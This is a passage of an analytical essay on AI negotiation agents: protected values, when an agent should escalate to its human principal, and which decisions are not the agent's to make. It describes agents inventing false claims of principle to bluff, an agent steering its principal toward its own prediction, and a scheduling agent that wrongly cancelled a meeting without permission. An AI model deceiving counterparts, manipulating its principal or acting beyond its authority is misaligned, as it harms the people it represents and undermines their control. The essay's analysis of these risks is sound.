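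Her exception for a public-health order means her objection isn't absolute, but like any concession under duress, it doesn't show what, if anything, she would take in exchange for agreeing to cremation. If the agent had asked only whether she would ever accept cremation, it might have recorded "yes" and started to bargain.

Mara has also said that the service "must" be on a Saturday. When her agent asks the same questions about the date, she explains that several cousins work during the week, and that she wouldn't mind the Tuesday if they could all come. Her "must" was about attendance, so this time the agents can safely look for a trade.

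Asking about exceptions is risky because the question may create flexibility instead of revealing what was already there. Tenbrunsel and colleagues cite experiments by Baron and Leshner in which people became more willing to trade off a protected value after thinking of cases where the benefit of violating it would outweigh the harm. An agent trying to reach a deal could use such questions to talk Mara out of her objection, one hypothetical at a time. It is safer for the agent to treat an exception she has imagined as information about her reasons, and to get her explicit permission before acting on it.

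Another test varies the options instead of the payment. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, consider a shopper who values both frugality and quality and must choose between a flimsy table for 100 dollars and a sturdy one for 200. Buying the flimsy table promotes frugality but sets back quality. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it promotes both values and the conflict disappears. By their definition, two values conflict inherently only if, in every situation, every action that promotes one sets back the other.

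An agent can prove that a conflict is not inherent by finding one option that serves both values. If it finds none, the conflict may still not be inherent, because the agent may have missed an option. By this definition, Mara's duty to her religion and Tom's duty to their father's wishes don't conflict inherently, since the siblings could have met both if their father had asked for burial. But he asked for cremation, so they still face a conflict that the agents may be unable to avoid.

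### Inferring values from what people write

Interviews take up a principal's time, and the other side may refuse one, so researchers have tried to infer people's values from their past writing. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who disagree have less similar values than people who agree.

They started with pairs of comments on Reddit, a discussion site, that crowd workers had labelled as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The comments came from five forums on Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, and the Democratic and Republican parties. The researchers then gathered 11.4 million other comments by about 19,000 of the same users. They trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise ten basic values such as security, achievement and self-direction. They built a profile of each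 user by counting how often the user's comments touched on each value, then compared the profiles of the two people in each pair.

They ran 100 tests, one for each combination of the five forums, four similarity measures and five minimum profile sizes. Most of the tests favoured the hypothesis that value profiles were no less similar among people who disagreed. Only six gave reasonable support to the opposite view, meaning the data were more than three times as likely if disagreeing users had less similar values. Five of the six came from the Black Lives Matter forum, where profiles varied most. The other came from the Brexit forum and was based on few users.

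In a second experiment, 26 people completed a standard questionnaire about their values and judged whether they agreed with selected comments. Most of these comparisons were inconclusive. Adding value profiles to a program that predicts agreement from the text of two comments improved its predictions only slightly.

Van der Meer and colleagues looked at examples where profiles and disagreement did not match, and found five reasons:

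- Some profiles contained too little information, because the user had written little about values or the model had missed it.
- Some comments involved no apparent reasoning about values, such as factual answers to a question.
- Some users disagreed about whether a decision was good without explaining what they meant by good.
- Some disagreed with only part of a comment, whereas the profiles compared two whole people.
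- A few labels were wrong, for example because the crowd workers had misread sarcasm.

A current language model would probably miss fewer values and misread less sarcasm. But it could not recover reasons that people never gave, and comparing two people's profiles would still not explain a particular dispute between them. Mara and Tom might both write often about family and tradition, and so have almost identical profiles, yet disagree about cremation because they apply those values differently.

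The profiles also rest on the assumption that people mention most often what they value most. That assumption fits protected values poorly. Mara may never have written about cremation, because she had no reason to until her father died. An agent could still use a profile to decide what to ask her about, provided it doesn't treat a value's absence from the profile as permission to trade it off.

### Asking a language model to sort the disagreement

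*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines the argument itself, using a language model to sort disagreements into four kinds. Mara and Tom's disagreement about the funeral could be any of these. They have a value conflict if she puts religious duty first and he puts their father's wishes first. They differ over a definition if both want a "dignified" funeral but she means an intact body and he means no fuss. They differ in their assumptions if she believes their father asked for cremation only to save money. They have different priorities if both care about religion and their father's wishes but rank them differently.

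Sorting disagreements this way would help an agent decide when to look for evidence about a disputed fact and when to ask its principal what a word means. Either step could end the dispute without anyone giving up a principle.

TruthSplit first extracts a text's claims, the evidence offered for them and the unstated assumptions. It then checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claim is consistent with each of six worldviews, including a libertarian, a communist and a religious-conservative one. For each worldview, the researchers wrote a profile of its core values, principles and definitions of contested terms. For example, "freedom" means the absence of coercion to the libertarian and the capability to flourish to the social democrat. A language model uses each profile to derive a position on the claim, then compares the positions to find where they differ.

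The evaluation does not establish whether these diagnoses are right. Three philosophy students and 52 other participants rated how usable and understandable the system was, and Stieger and colleagues say they left the correctness of its explanations for future work. The larger group rated their understanding of the analysis 4.07 out of 5. An agent that acted on a clear but mistaken explanation could bargain over a principle more confidently than it would have without it.

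The profiles are also uncertain. The philosophy students rated how important each of 16 ideological dimensions was to each worldview, and in 39 percent of cases their ratings differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale. Even an accurate profile would describe a type of person rather than an individual. If Tom's agent assigned Mara to the religious-conservative worldview, it might happen to be right about her view of cremation but wrongly assume that she objects to a woman leading the service. It would do better to ask her questions based on the four kinds of disagreement.

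### Storing the reasons behind a choice

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ways of representing what people want discard the information an agent would need. A utility function, such as the weighted sum in negotiation software, records what somebody chooses but not why. Somebody who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Mara's refusal of cremation would also look the same whether it came from her faith, a passing mood or fear of what her aunts will think.

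Free text can include reasons, but it doesn't restrict what counts as a value, so an instruction file might contain a deep commitment next to a slogan without distinguishing them. The model also has to work out how the principles fit together. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a system told to "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't determine whether the system should supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that define what counts as a value and record how it is justified.

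Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method of collecting values for training AI systems. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces the method and defines a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

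The researchers tried the method on 500 people, representative of the American population by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three contentious questions, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them about what they would consider in responding and about times they had made similar choices. It turned each person's answers into a "values card", a short, titled list of those considerations that the person could edit.

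Participants next read stories, written by a language model, about people who switched from acting on one value to acting on another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from one card to the other. The resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows is the moral graph.

To test whether people accepted the result, the researchers showed participants their own card beside two others, one judged wiser and one judged less wise by other people. Of those asked, 89 percent agreed that their value was in a fair position. Edelman and colleagues later cite this figure as agreement that both the process and the output were fair, which is a broader claim than the one participants were asked about. The figure doesn't measure whether the cards captured people's values correctly, and nobody had to live with a decision based on the graph.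 A person can agree that their view got a fair hearing on a stranger's problem and still refuse to give way in a decision about their own father's body.

The method also avoids some of the conflicts that matter most to a bargaining agent. When participants began with a statement such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good lay behind it. Someone who started from the Bible's authority might end with a card about helping the girl consult trusted mentors. For this reason, Klingefjord and colleagues regard many value conflicts as illusory, and they leave the roughly 4 percent they could not resolve out of the graph. This may be sensible for guiding a chatbot's advice. But if an interviewer turned Mara's "no cremation" into "treat the body with respect", the card would omit the rule itself, which is what matters to her, and her agent might conclude that a respectful cremation would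 do.

A structured record for a negotiating agent would therefore need to include the refusal, the reason for it, and whether the agent may trade the refusal away. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. Their argument is a good reason to store more than a weight, but there is no evidence yet that doing so helps agents recognise protected values in a negotiation.

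### A principle treated as a price, or a price as a principle

Language models have so far been better at trading interests than at recognising which kind of disagreement they face. *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations* (Chen, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, analysed prompts that people had tested in simulated negotiations. It found that the bots excelled at trades between ordinary interests but struggled with beliefs and values, where they oversimplified moral reasoning or obscured cultural considerations. The thesis recommends that a human validate the agent's actions. Newer models may reason better about values, but an agent would not learn what a principal has left unsaid through better reasoning alone.

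If Mara's agent treats her principle as something it can trade and accepts cremation in exchange for the Saturday, she may find out only when the funeral home confirms the arrangements. She can back out of the deal if she finds out in time, but Tom will already have relied on it and will have reason to distrust the next one. If she finds out too late, no payment can restore what she has lost.

Some training methods could encourage this error. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains language models on 25 pairs of personas with opposed values, such as one that puts speed above everything and another that keeps to proven, traditional methods. A language model judges whether both agents have explicitly consented to the same plan. That test is reasonable when both personas can compromise, but it doesn't distinguish a compromise from an agent giving up something it was supposed to protect, so an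 agreement to cremate would count as a success.

If Tom's agent mistakenly reports his preference for the Tuesday as a matter of conscience, Mara's agent may stop making offers, and the siblings lose the 200 dollars they could have shared. In the logging experiment, among pairs with strong alternatives, the essay on principles lowered the combined score by about 7 percent. Those students also liked their opponents less and found them less credible. The loss can be much larger when the parties are at war and the issue they have wrongly declared sacred is the one holding up a ceasefire.

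One of these errors is also easier to notice than the other. Mara will discover that her father has been cremated, but she may never learn that Tom would have given up the Tuesday for 150 dollars. A developer who corrected agents only after complaints would hear mostly about violated principles and might make the agents too cautious. Rewarding completed deals would make them less cautious. To find both errors, a developer would have to ask principals afterwards about the offers their agents turned down as well as the ones they accepted.

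### Principles claimed for advantage

Some objections are bluffs, and a bluff can be profitable even when the dispute is only about a price. Suppose Mara's agent announces that, as a matter of principle, she will never pay a relative more than 110 dollars for a favour. If Tom's agent believes this, it accepts 110 dollars, because that leaves Tom 10 dollars better off than keeping the Tuesday would. Mara then gains 190 dollars instead of the 100 she would have gained at a price of 200.

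Tom's agent can use the same tactic and announce that he will never accept less than 290. Each agent therefore has a reason to invent a principle, but if both do so and hold to their claims, they cannot agree on a price and the siblings lose the whole 200 dollars. Agents may also do this unintentionally, by presenting a soft preference as a hard limit.

Language models make such claims easier to invent. A person who invents a religious objection has to keep up the story in front of people who may know them, while an agent can write a plausible one in seconds and has no reputation to lose. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are somewhat harder to fabricate than slogans, because people learn what to pay attention to only by acting on a value regularly. But they tested this on participants they assumed to be well-meaning and left malicious ones for later work. A language model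 is trained on many descriptions of sincere conviction and could probably produce a convincing card for a value that its principal has never held.

One possible check is to penalize withdrawing a claim of principle. For example, the agents could agree beforehand that if Tom's agent declares burial out of the question, Tom may not later accept money for it. A bluffer would then lose the payment he was hoping for, but the rule would take nothing from a sincere objector who would refuse the money anyway. The rule would not have stopped Mara's claim about the 110 dollars, since she never meant to withdraw it. It could also block people who hold a value sincerely but later find an acceptable arrangement, as the Lacandon Maya did, so the principals should be able to lift it in person.

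The principals could also state what they will not trade before either side makes an offer. Tom would then have to decide whether to claim an objection to burial before he knew how much it might earn him. This works only for matters they can foresee. Each principal would also have to confirm the list, because otherwise an agent could add false items to it.

A neutral go-between could reduce the incentive to bluff. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a language model that works out each side's interests from a short, confidential conversation but doesn't bargain for either. It can propose a replacement for their agreement, which becomes binding only if both accept. Mara could tell such a model, without Tom's agent finding out, that she would pay up to 300 dollars, so she would have less need to invent a principle. If the model misunderstood her and proposed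 a deal that included cremation, she could refuse it. But a party who exaggerates to the go-between may still get a more favourable proposal.

Edelman and colleagues list as an open research question how to stop agents from manipulating others by falsely claiming principled commitments. Until it has an answer, Tom's agent can reasonably ask that Mara herself confirm her objection to cremation. It should ask politely and without making an offer, because she may well be telling the truth.

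## When is asking the human worth the cost?

An agent that isn't sure what its principal wants can ask, which researchers call elicitation. But every question takes the principal's time, and the answer may come too late to be useful. Whether to ask depends on how likely the agent is to be right without asking, how bad a mistake would be, and how much trouble the question causes.

### The escalation threshold

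Suppose the funeral home has two Saturdays free and Mara's agent thinks she would prefer the earlier one. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *w* the cost of a wrong choice, and *c* the cost of asking her. If the agent goes ahead, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it asks, it pays *c* whatever she answers. It should therefore ask when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the same as

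*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. An agent should ask instead of acting when its probability of being right is below this threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose that answering a question takes 20 dollars' worth of Mara's attention. If the funeral home charges 80 dollars to change a booking, the threshold for going ahead without asking is 1 − 20/80, or 75 percent. An agent that is 85 percent sure should go ahead, because the expected cost of a mistake is 12 dollars, less than the 20 dollars for asking. If the cousins have already bought train tickets and a mistake would cost 400 dollars, the threshold rises to 95 percent. The same agent should then ask, because the expected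 cost of going ahead is 60 dollars. The agent should never ask when a question would cost more than the mistake it could prevent, as might be the case with the colour of the napkins.

This version of the rule assumes that Mara is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold for cases where whoever the agent asks can also be wrong. If they are right with probability *q*, asking costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *c*/*w*. In Shaikh's model, one language model hands a task to a stronger one, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. If Mara is exhausted and would answer correctly only 90 percent of the time, the threshold for the 400-dollar mistake falls from 95 to 85 percent.

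An overconfident agent asks too rarely. If it overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points, it is 95 percent confident when it is right only 80 percent of the time. Going ahead without asking then has an expected cost of 80 dollars, four times the cost of the question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, overconfidence lowers the threshold an agent actually applies by exactly the amount of the overestimate. Most of the eight language models they tested were overconfident.

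An underconfident agent asks too often, but each needless question wastes at most 20 dollars, while failing to ask can waste up to 380. A developer who doubts an agent's calibration so has some reason to set the threshold higher than the formula suggests, although needless questions add up. Shaikh argues that improving an agent's calibration helps more than refining its decision rule.

### From email assistants to language models

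The idea of weighing an interruption against a mistake long predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed twelve principles for software in which either the user or the program can take the initiative. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

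A program that can do nothing, ask, or act needs two thresholds. Suppose that asking costs 1, opening the calendar when the user doesn't want it costs 10, and failing to open it when they do costs 5. If the user wants the calendar with probability *p*, the expected cost is 5*p* for doing nothing, 1 for asking, and 10(1 − *p*) for acting. The program should do nothing when *p* is below 20 percent, ask when it is between 20 and 90 percent, and act above that. The upper threshold is 1 − 1/10, the same formula as before. The lower one exists because the program can also leave things as they are, just as the siblings' agents can keep the Tuesday.

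Horvitz recognised that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, and a failure to help does more harm when they are in a hurry. He also recommended that a program do less when it is unsure, so that what it does is correct. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, Mara's agent might ask the funeral home to hold both Saturdays until she has time to choose.

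Later researchers have paid more attention to how the agent would use the answer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model list what the user might want and estimate how likely each one is. For each question it could ask, the model considers the possible answers, revises its estimates for each answer, and calculates how much better its best action would be on average. It asks the question only if this gain exceeds the cost of asking.

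This method accounts for the stakes, which a fixed confidence threshold ignores. In one test, the agent had to either guess an animal for 1 point or diagnose an illness for 10 points, so at the same level of confidence, a question about the illness could be worth much more. Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

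An agent can be very uncertain and still have no reason to ask, because the answer may not change its plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of a question by how much worse the agent's plan could turn out without the answer, and its tests include facts that leave the plan unchanged. If the florist has only lilies, Mara's agent gains nothing by asking whether she prefers roses.

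The cost of a question varies too. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the questions an agent asks and adds a surcharge for those that are hard to read or avoidable. A choice between two dates might cost Mara $20 worth of attention, while three pages of catering options could cost her far more.

### Which offer to ask about first

A negotiating agent may be unsure what dozens of possible offers are worth to its principal, and it can't ask about them all. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, give each offer an index that determines which one to ask about first and when to stop.

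They adapt a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Someone faces a row of closed boxes with unknown prizes, must pay a fee to open each box, and can keep only one prize. Here the boxes are offers, the prizes are what the offers are worth, and the fee is the bother of a question. The index *z* of an offer is the solution to

E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] = *c*

where *x* is the uncertain worth of making the offer, *c* is the cost of asking about it, and E means the average over the possible values of *x*. If the agent already had something worth *z* in hand, asking about the offer would gain it exactly as much on average as the question cost. An offer with a wide range of possible values can have a high index even if its average is ordinary, because the agent can drop it if the answer is disappointing.

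The agent asks about the offer with the highest index if that index is higher than the value of the best option it already has. After each answer, it compares the remaining indices with the value of its best option so far, and stops asking when none is higher.

In the researchers' example, Alice's agent is buying software for her. The supplier has proposed two deals, and the agent could propose a third. Values run from 0 to 1, and every value within an offer's range is equally likely. Going without the software is worth 0.2 to Alice, and each question the agent asks her subtracts 0.2 from the value she ends up with.

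| Offer | Worth to Alice | Chance the supplier agrees | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Certain | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Certain | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 percent | 0.325 |

For Offer 1, the equation becomes (1 − *z*)²/2 = 0.2, so *z* is 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37. Offer 2 is certain to be worth more than its index, so its index is the average worth minus the cost of asking, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The supplier may refuse Offer 3, and because the negotiation is about to end, a refusal would leave Alice with 0.2. Acceptance would give her 0.8 to 0.9. Weighting the two outcomes equally gives a range of 0.5 to 0.55, with an average of 0.525, and subtracting the cost of asking leaves an index of 0.325.

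The agent therefore asks about Offer 1 first, although Offers 1 and 2 have the same average. If Alice says Offer 1 is worth more than 0.325 to her, the agent accepts it. Otherwise it asks about Offer 3 and then proposes it whatever she says, because making that offer is worth at least 0.5. It never asks about Offer 2. After subtracting the cost of the questions, this plan is worth about 0.35 to Alice on average.

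The agent asks about Offer 3, even though the answer can't change what it does, because Baarslag and Gerding let it propose or accept only offers whose exact worth it knows. This precaution ensures that it never commits Alice to something worse than no deal, but in this example it gives up a lot of value. Offer 3 is certain to be worth more to her than going without the software, and proposing it without asking would be worth 0.525 on average. If an agent has to ask, the index is a good guide to the order of its questions, but it doesn't establish that asking is necessary.

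Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, relax the requirement for exact values. Their agent asks whether an offer is worth more than some level, and can stop asking once another offer is clearly better. They prove that a question has no value if none of its answers would change the order in which the agent makes its offers.

Even a question that could change the order in which an agent makes its offers may be worth little. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, calculate how much an answer adds across all the offers an agent plans to make. In an example adapted from theirs, Mara's agent can make Tom two offers in turn. One is worth 0.7 to her, and the other is worth between 0.5 and 1. The agent would start with the uncertain offer, which averages 0.75. If it asked Mara and learned that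 this offer was worth less than 0.75, the average would fall to 0.625 and the agent would start with the 0.7 offer instead.

The question helps only if Mara gives that answer, which has a 50 percent chance, and Tom would have accepted either offer. If he has an 80 percent chance of accepting each, the chance that he would accept both is 64 percent. When both conditions hold, the gain is 0.075, so the question is worth 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.075 = 0.024. This value is so low because the agent can usually make the second offer if Tom refuses the first.

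### The cost of waiting for an answer

A principal may take hours to reply or not reply at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes agents that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California. Each agent, called Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user to give presentations, and order the user's lunch.

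The first version of the agent learned from a user's past choices when to ask and when to act. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set it to act on its own after five minutes without a reply. One agent reached this limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

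The replacement planned several steps ahead. For example, Friday could ask the user, postpone the meeting to give the user more time, ask again, and then decide alone. To choose a plan, it weighed how good the user's decision and its own were likely to be, how soon the user might reply, and how much disruption it would cause by keeping people waiting or by postponing. It took a decision back when the expected disruption from waiting longer outweighed the benefit of having the user decide.

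For a small meeting in the user's office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 if the agent Friday decided alone, −277 if it asked the user and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked but took the decision back when necessary. Postponing the meeting helped most when the user was moderately likely to reply, because the extra time didn't help if the user was about to answer anyway or couldn't be reached. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months in 2000, and the new version never repeated the old one's worst mistakes.

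In the basic rule, the cost of asking can include delay. If Mara takes three hours to reply and each hour of delay costs 20 dollars, a question costs 80 dollars instead of 20. The threshold for the 400-dollar mistake then falls from 95 to 80 percent. If she is likely to take 19 hours or more, asking would cost at least as much as the mistake, and the agent should choose a Saturday itself.

An agent loses less time if it does other work while it waits for a reply. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that rely on the same person for answers. Each agent can search its records for the missing information, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the reply may arrive while it is doing that work. If it finds the answer itself in the meantime, it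 can withdraw the question.

When several questions are waiting, the best one to answer first depends on all of them, so an agent can't work out its own question's priority without knowing about the others. In simulations, a coordination method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. If Mara had one agent for the catering and another for the service, they would do better to agree on which question to send her first.

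Answers also lose value as an agent gets further into a task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. On one set of tasks, agents that weren't told the goal at the start succeeded at least once in three attempts 78 percent of the time if they learned it a tenth of the way through. If they learned it 70 percent of the way through, they did so 39 percent of the time, about the same as if they had never learned it. Details about which data to use helped until roughly halfway. An answer can't undo work the agent has already committed to, so the siblings' agents should ask about burial or cremation before they negotiate over the date.

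### A mistake without a price

To apply the threshold to the cremation, the agent needs a dollar figure for the harm a mistake would do to Mara, which she would probably refuse to name. Her agent could instead enter a very large number, such as 2 million dollars, which gives a threshold of 99.999 percent. In practice a calibrated agent would then always ask. That is the right behaviour, even if the figure doesn't measure her loss.

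However, a high price does not protect Mara from an overconfident agent. The formula's threshold never exceeds 100 percent, so an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten points will go ahead when its true chance is 90 percent, however high the price. Calibration is also harder to establish for this decision than for routine purchases, because Mara will bury her father only once. If 95 percent of the people in her town would accept cremation, an agent that is 95 percent sure each of them would accept it is calibrated across the town, even though it is wrong about Mara.

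The protection weakens further if the principal can make mistakes. As the loss from a wrong act grows, Shaikh's threshold approaches *q*, the probability that the principal answers correctly, rather than 100 percent. If Mara misreads one request in twenty, *q* is 95 percent, so an agent that is 97 percent sure of her wishes should act without asking, whether the mistake would cost 2 million dollars or 2 billion.

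Assigning cremation an infinite cost gives every plan that might lead to it the same infinite expected cost, so the agent can't prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a 50 percent risk. Any finite cost avoids this problem, but the agent will again accept a risk of cremation for a large enough benefit. At 2 million dollars, a 1 percent risk has an expected cost of 20,000 dollars, and the agent would accept it for any benefit worth more than that.

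Scerri and colleagues successfully used an infinite cost to stop Friday from postponing the same meeting a fourth time. This worked because Friday could always tell whether it was about to do so, with no small probabilities involved. Their users could also forbid an action outright, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and Friday would plan around the ban. Mara could likewise forbid her agent to agree to a cremation, however confident it was about her wishes.

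*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so an agent that was certain of Mara's consent would still have to ask her about the cremation, because it is irreversible. The agent can therefore use the confidence threshold for ordinary decisions without relying on it for the most important ones.

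The index for choosing questions is harder to repair because it requires a value for every offer on a single scale. Mohammad and Nakadai explain that asking whether an offer is worth more than a given level means asking the principal to choose between that offer and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes. Mara's agent might ask whether she would prefer a certain burial on Tuesday, or a 99 percent chance of burial on Saturday and a 1 percent chance of cremation.

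If she refuses the gamble however small the chance of cremation, the scale can't represent her preference for the Saturday burial over the Tuesday one. With cremation at 0 and the Saturday burial at 1, the Tuesday burial must also be at 1. The question may also offend her, just as offers of money angered absolutists in the Israeli and Palestinian surveys. The agent would do better to ask her whether it may agree to a cremation at all, and use the index only for the arrangements she is willing to trade.

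### A decision nobody can undo

An agent can account for irreversibility by putting a value on keeping options open. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) does this by distinguishing between what an agent gains by learning something before it chooses and what it loses by choosing later. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the father's solicitor will find a letter in which he changed his mind and asked for burial. The funeral home can wait three days for the solicitor to finish looking, at a cost of 150 dollars. Waiting is worthwhile if avoiding a mistaken cremation is worth more than 1,500 dollars, because a tenth of that value is then more than 150 dollars. The agent doesn't need to put an exact price on the mistake.

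*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing over a decision is most useful before the agent commits to a course of action, so a warning should come while recovery is still possible. *Relic* (2026) suggests that an organisation of agents might continue on its own while a human's judgement is pending, but hold back irreversible actions. The siblings' agents could reserve a hall and collect the relatives' addresses while the question of cremation remained open.

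But keeping options open favours Mara. A family can bury a body and, at some cost and distress, have it exhumed and cremated later, but it can't undo a cremation. An agent that gave enough weight to reversibility would always choose burial, and Tom could fairly object that his father's wish was overruled for a reason unrelated to its merits. A long postponement might work against Mara, though, since her religion discourages delay. The wish to keep options open can justify a short pause to look for a letter, but it is a poor way to decide between the two principles.

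### A principal who hasn't decided yet

The threshold is based on comparing the agent's choice with the answer its principal would give, so it only works if that answer exists. Baarslag and Gerding similarly assume that an offer's worth is certain once the user has replied. These assumptions are reasonable for most purchases, but Tom may never have considered whether his father's wish should override his sister's faith. He might say yes if his agent asks him today and no after an evening with Mara. If his agent is 80 percent sure that he would say yes, it isn't clear which of these answers it is predicting.

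The agent could instead try to predict what Tom would say after thinking it over. But it would have to decide how long he should think, whom he should talk to and what he should read first, and those choices might determine the answer. An agent scored on whether Tom agreed with its guess could also use those choices to steer him toward it. For example, it could ask him to imagine exceptions, which made people more willing to trade off protected values in Baron and Leshner's experiments.

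DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju test models on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. They say that no objectively correct answer exists, but they can still score the models on whether they predict a survey respondent's choice, because the respondent has already made it. When Tom hasn't chosen yet, asking him is valuable because it gives him the chance to make up his mind. A cost-benefit rule that counts only the information gained leaves this out. A better prediction also wouldn't settle whether his agent has the authority to choose for him.

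### When the two principals give different answers

Suppose instead that both siblings have made up their minds, and both agents know it. Neither agent would learn anything about its own principal by asking, so under the value-of-information rule a question has no value and still costs 20 dollars. An agent following the rule therefore wouldn't ask, even though this is when the siblings most need to hear from their agents, because only the siblings can resolve the disagreement.

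The agents could add a value for the chance that Mara and Tom will talk and find an arrangement they both accept. But they would still need to define a wrong act. Mara thinks cremation would be wrong and Tom thinks burial would be, so either choice is certain to be wrong for one of them. To compare the two mistakes, the agents would need a common scale for the siblings' losses and somebody entitled to decide how much each loss counts. The research group's agents could avoid this difficulty because everyone wanted the meeting to succeed, and Friday could choose whatever was best for the team. Scerri and colleagues also left out plans that put a decision to several people at once.

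A very high penalty for mistakes helps when an agent answers to one person, but here it would only make both agents ask questions whose answers they already know.

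## Which decisions are not the agent's to make?

Most people would object if an agent accepted a marriage proposal or pleaded guilty on their behalf without asking, even if they would have made the same choice. The escalation threshold doesn't account for this objection. An agent that follows it asks its principal only to find out the answer, so if it could predict every answer correctly, it would never need to ask.

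### Being right without permission

The objection rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People are entitled to make some choices themselves, even when somebody else would choose the same thing for them.
2. An agent may make such a choice for its principal only if the principal has authorised it to.
3. A prediction that the principal would agree is neither agreement nor authorisation.

If all three are true, accuracy alone gives an agent no authority over these choices.

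The entitlement doesn't extend to everything. If Mara's agent orders the white lilies she would have picked, she has nothing to complain about. But suppose she would have agreed to cremation for her brother's sake after an evening's thought, and her agent predicts this and agrees that afternoon. Mara gets the outcome she would have chosen, but she loses the chance to make the sacrifice herself, and Tom will never know whether she would have made it. She also has to answer to her congregation for a decision she didn't make.

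Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter could count all this as a disadvantage of acting alone. The agent would weigh Mara's wish to decide against the expected benefits, and would ask her if the benefits were too small to justify acting alone. This explains much of her complaint, but it also lets the agent bypass her whenever the gain exceeds its own estimate of what her right to decide is worth. Whether that is acceptable is a question of principle that no experiment will settle. The two views often lead to the same decision in practice, because no agent predicts perfectly and people usually care about being asked.

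The need for authorisation has exceptions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for autonomous systems, mentions agency of necessity, a doctrine that lets one person act for another without consent in narrow circumstances. If Mara were unconscious in hospital and the funeral home was about to cremate her father unless somebody objected, her agent would be right to object, whatever its mandate, because she couldn't answer and the decision couldn't wait. This justification doesn't apply if she can be reached by phone, even if the agent is 99 percent sure of her views.

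Predicting consent differs from obtaining it. A pollster who correctly forecasts Tom's vote hasn't cast it for him. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, quote a similar point from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock about advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Buchanan and Brock call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that signing one is a decision as well as evidence of what the person would decide. Likewise, if Mara writes "no cremation" in her agent's mandate, she has forbidden it. If the agent later finds signs that she has changed her mind, it should ask her, because the ban stands until she lifts it.

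Under this argument, an agent may still decide even very serious matters if its principal has authorised it to, but it may not treat a good guess as permission.

### What lawyers leave to their clients

Model Rule 1.2, reproduced in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), leaves the aims of a case to the client and requires the lawyer to consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, what plea to enter. The rule sorts decisions by subject, so a lawyer who has known a client for thirty years and could predict the answer has the same duty as one who has just met the client.

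Clients can still give permission in advance. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, which adopt the model rule, a client may authorise specific action without further consultation. The lawyer can rely on this permission until the client revokes it or circumstances change materially. Under a comment also published by the Legislature, a lawyer must promptly pass on a settlement offer unless the client has already said such an offer is acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to answer it.

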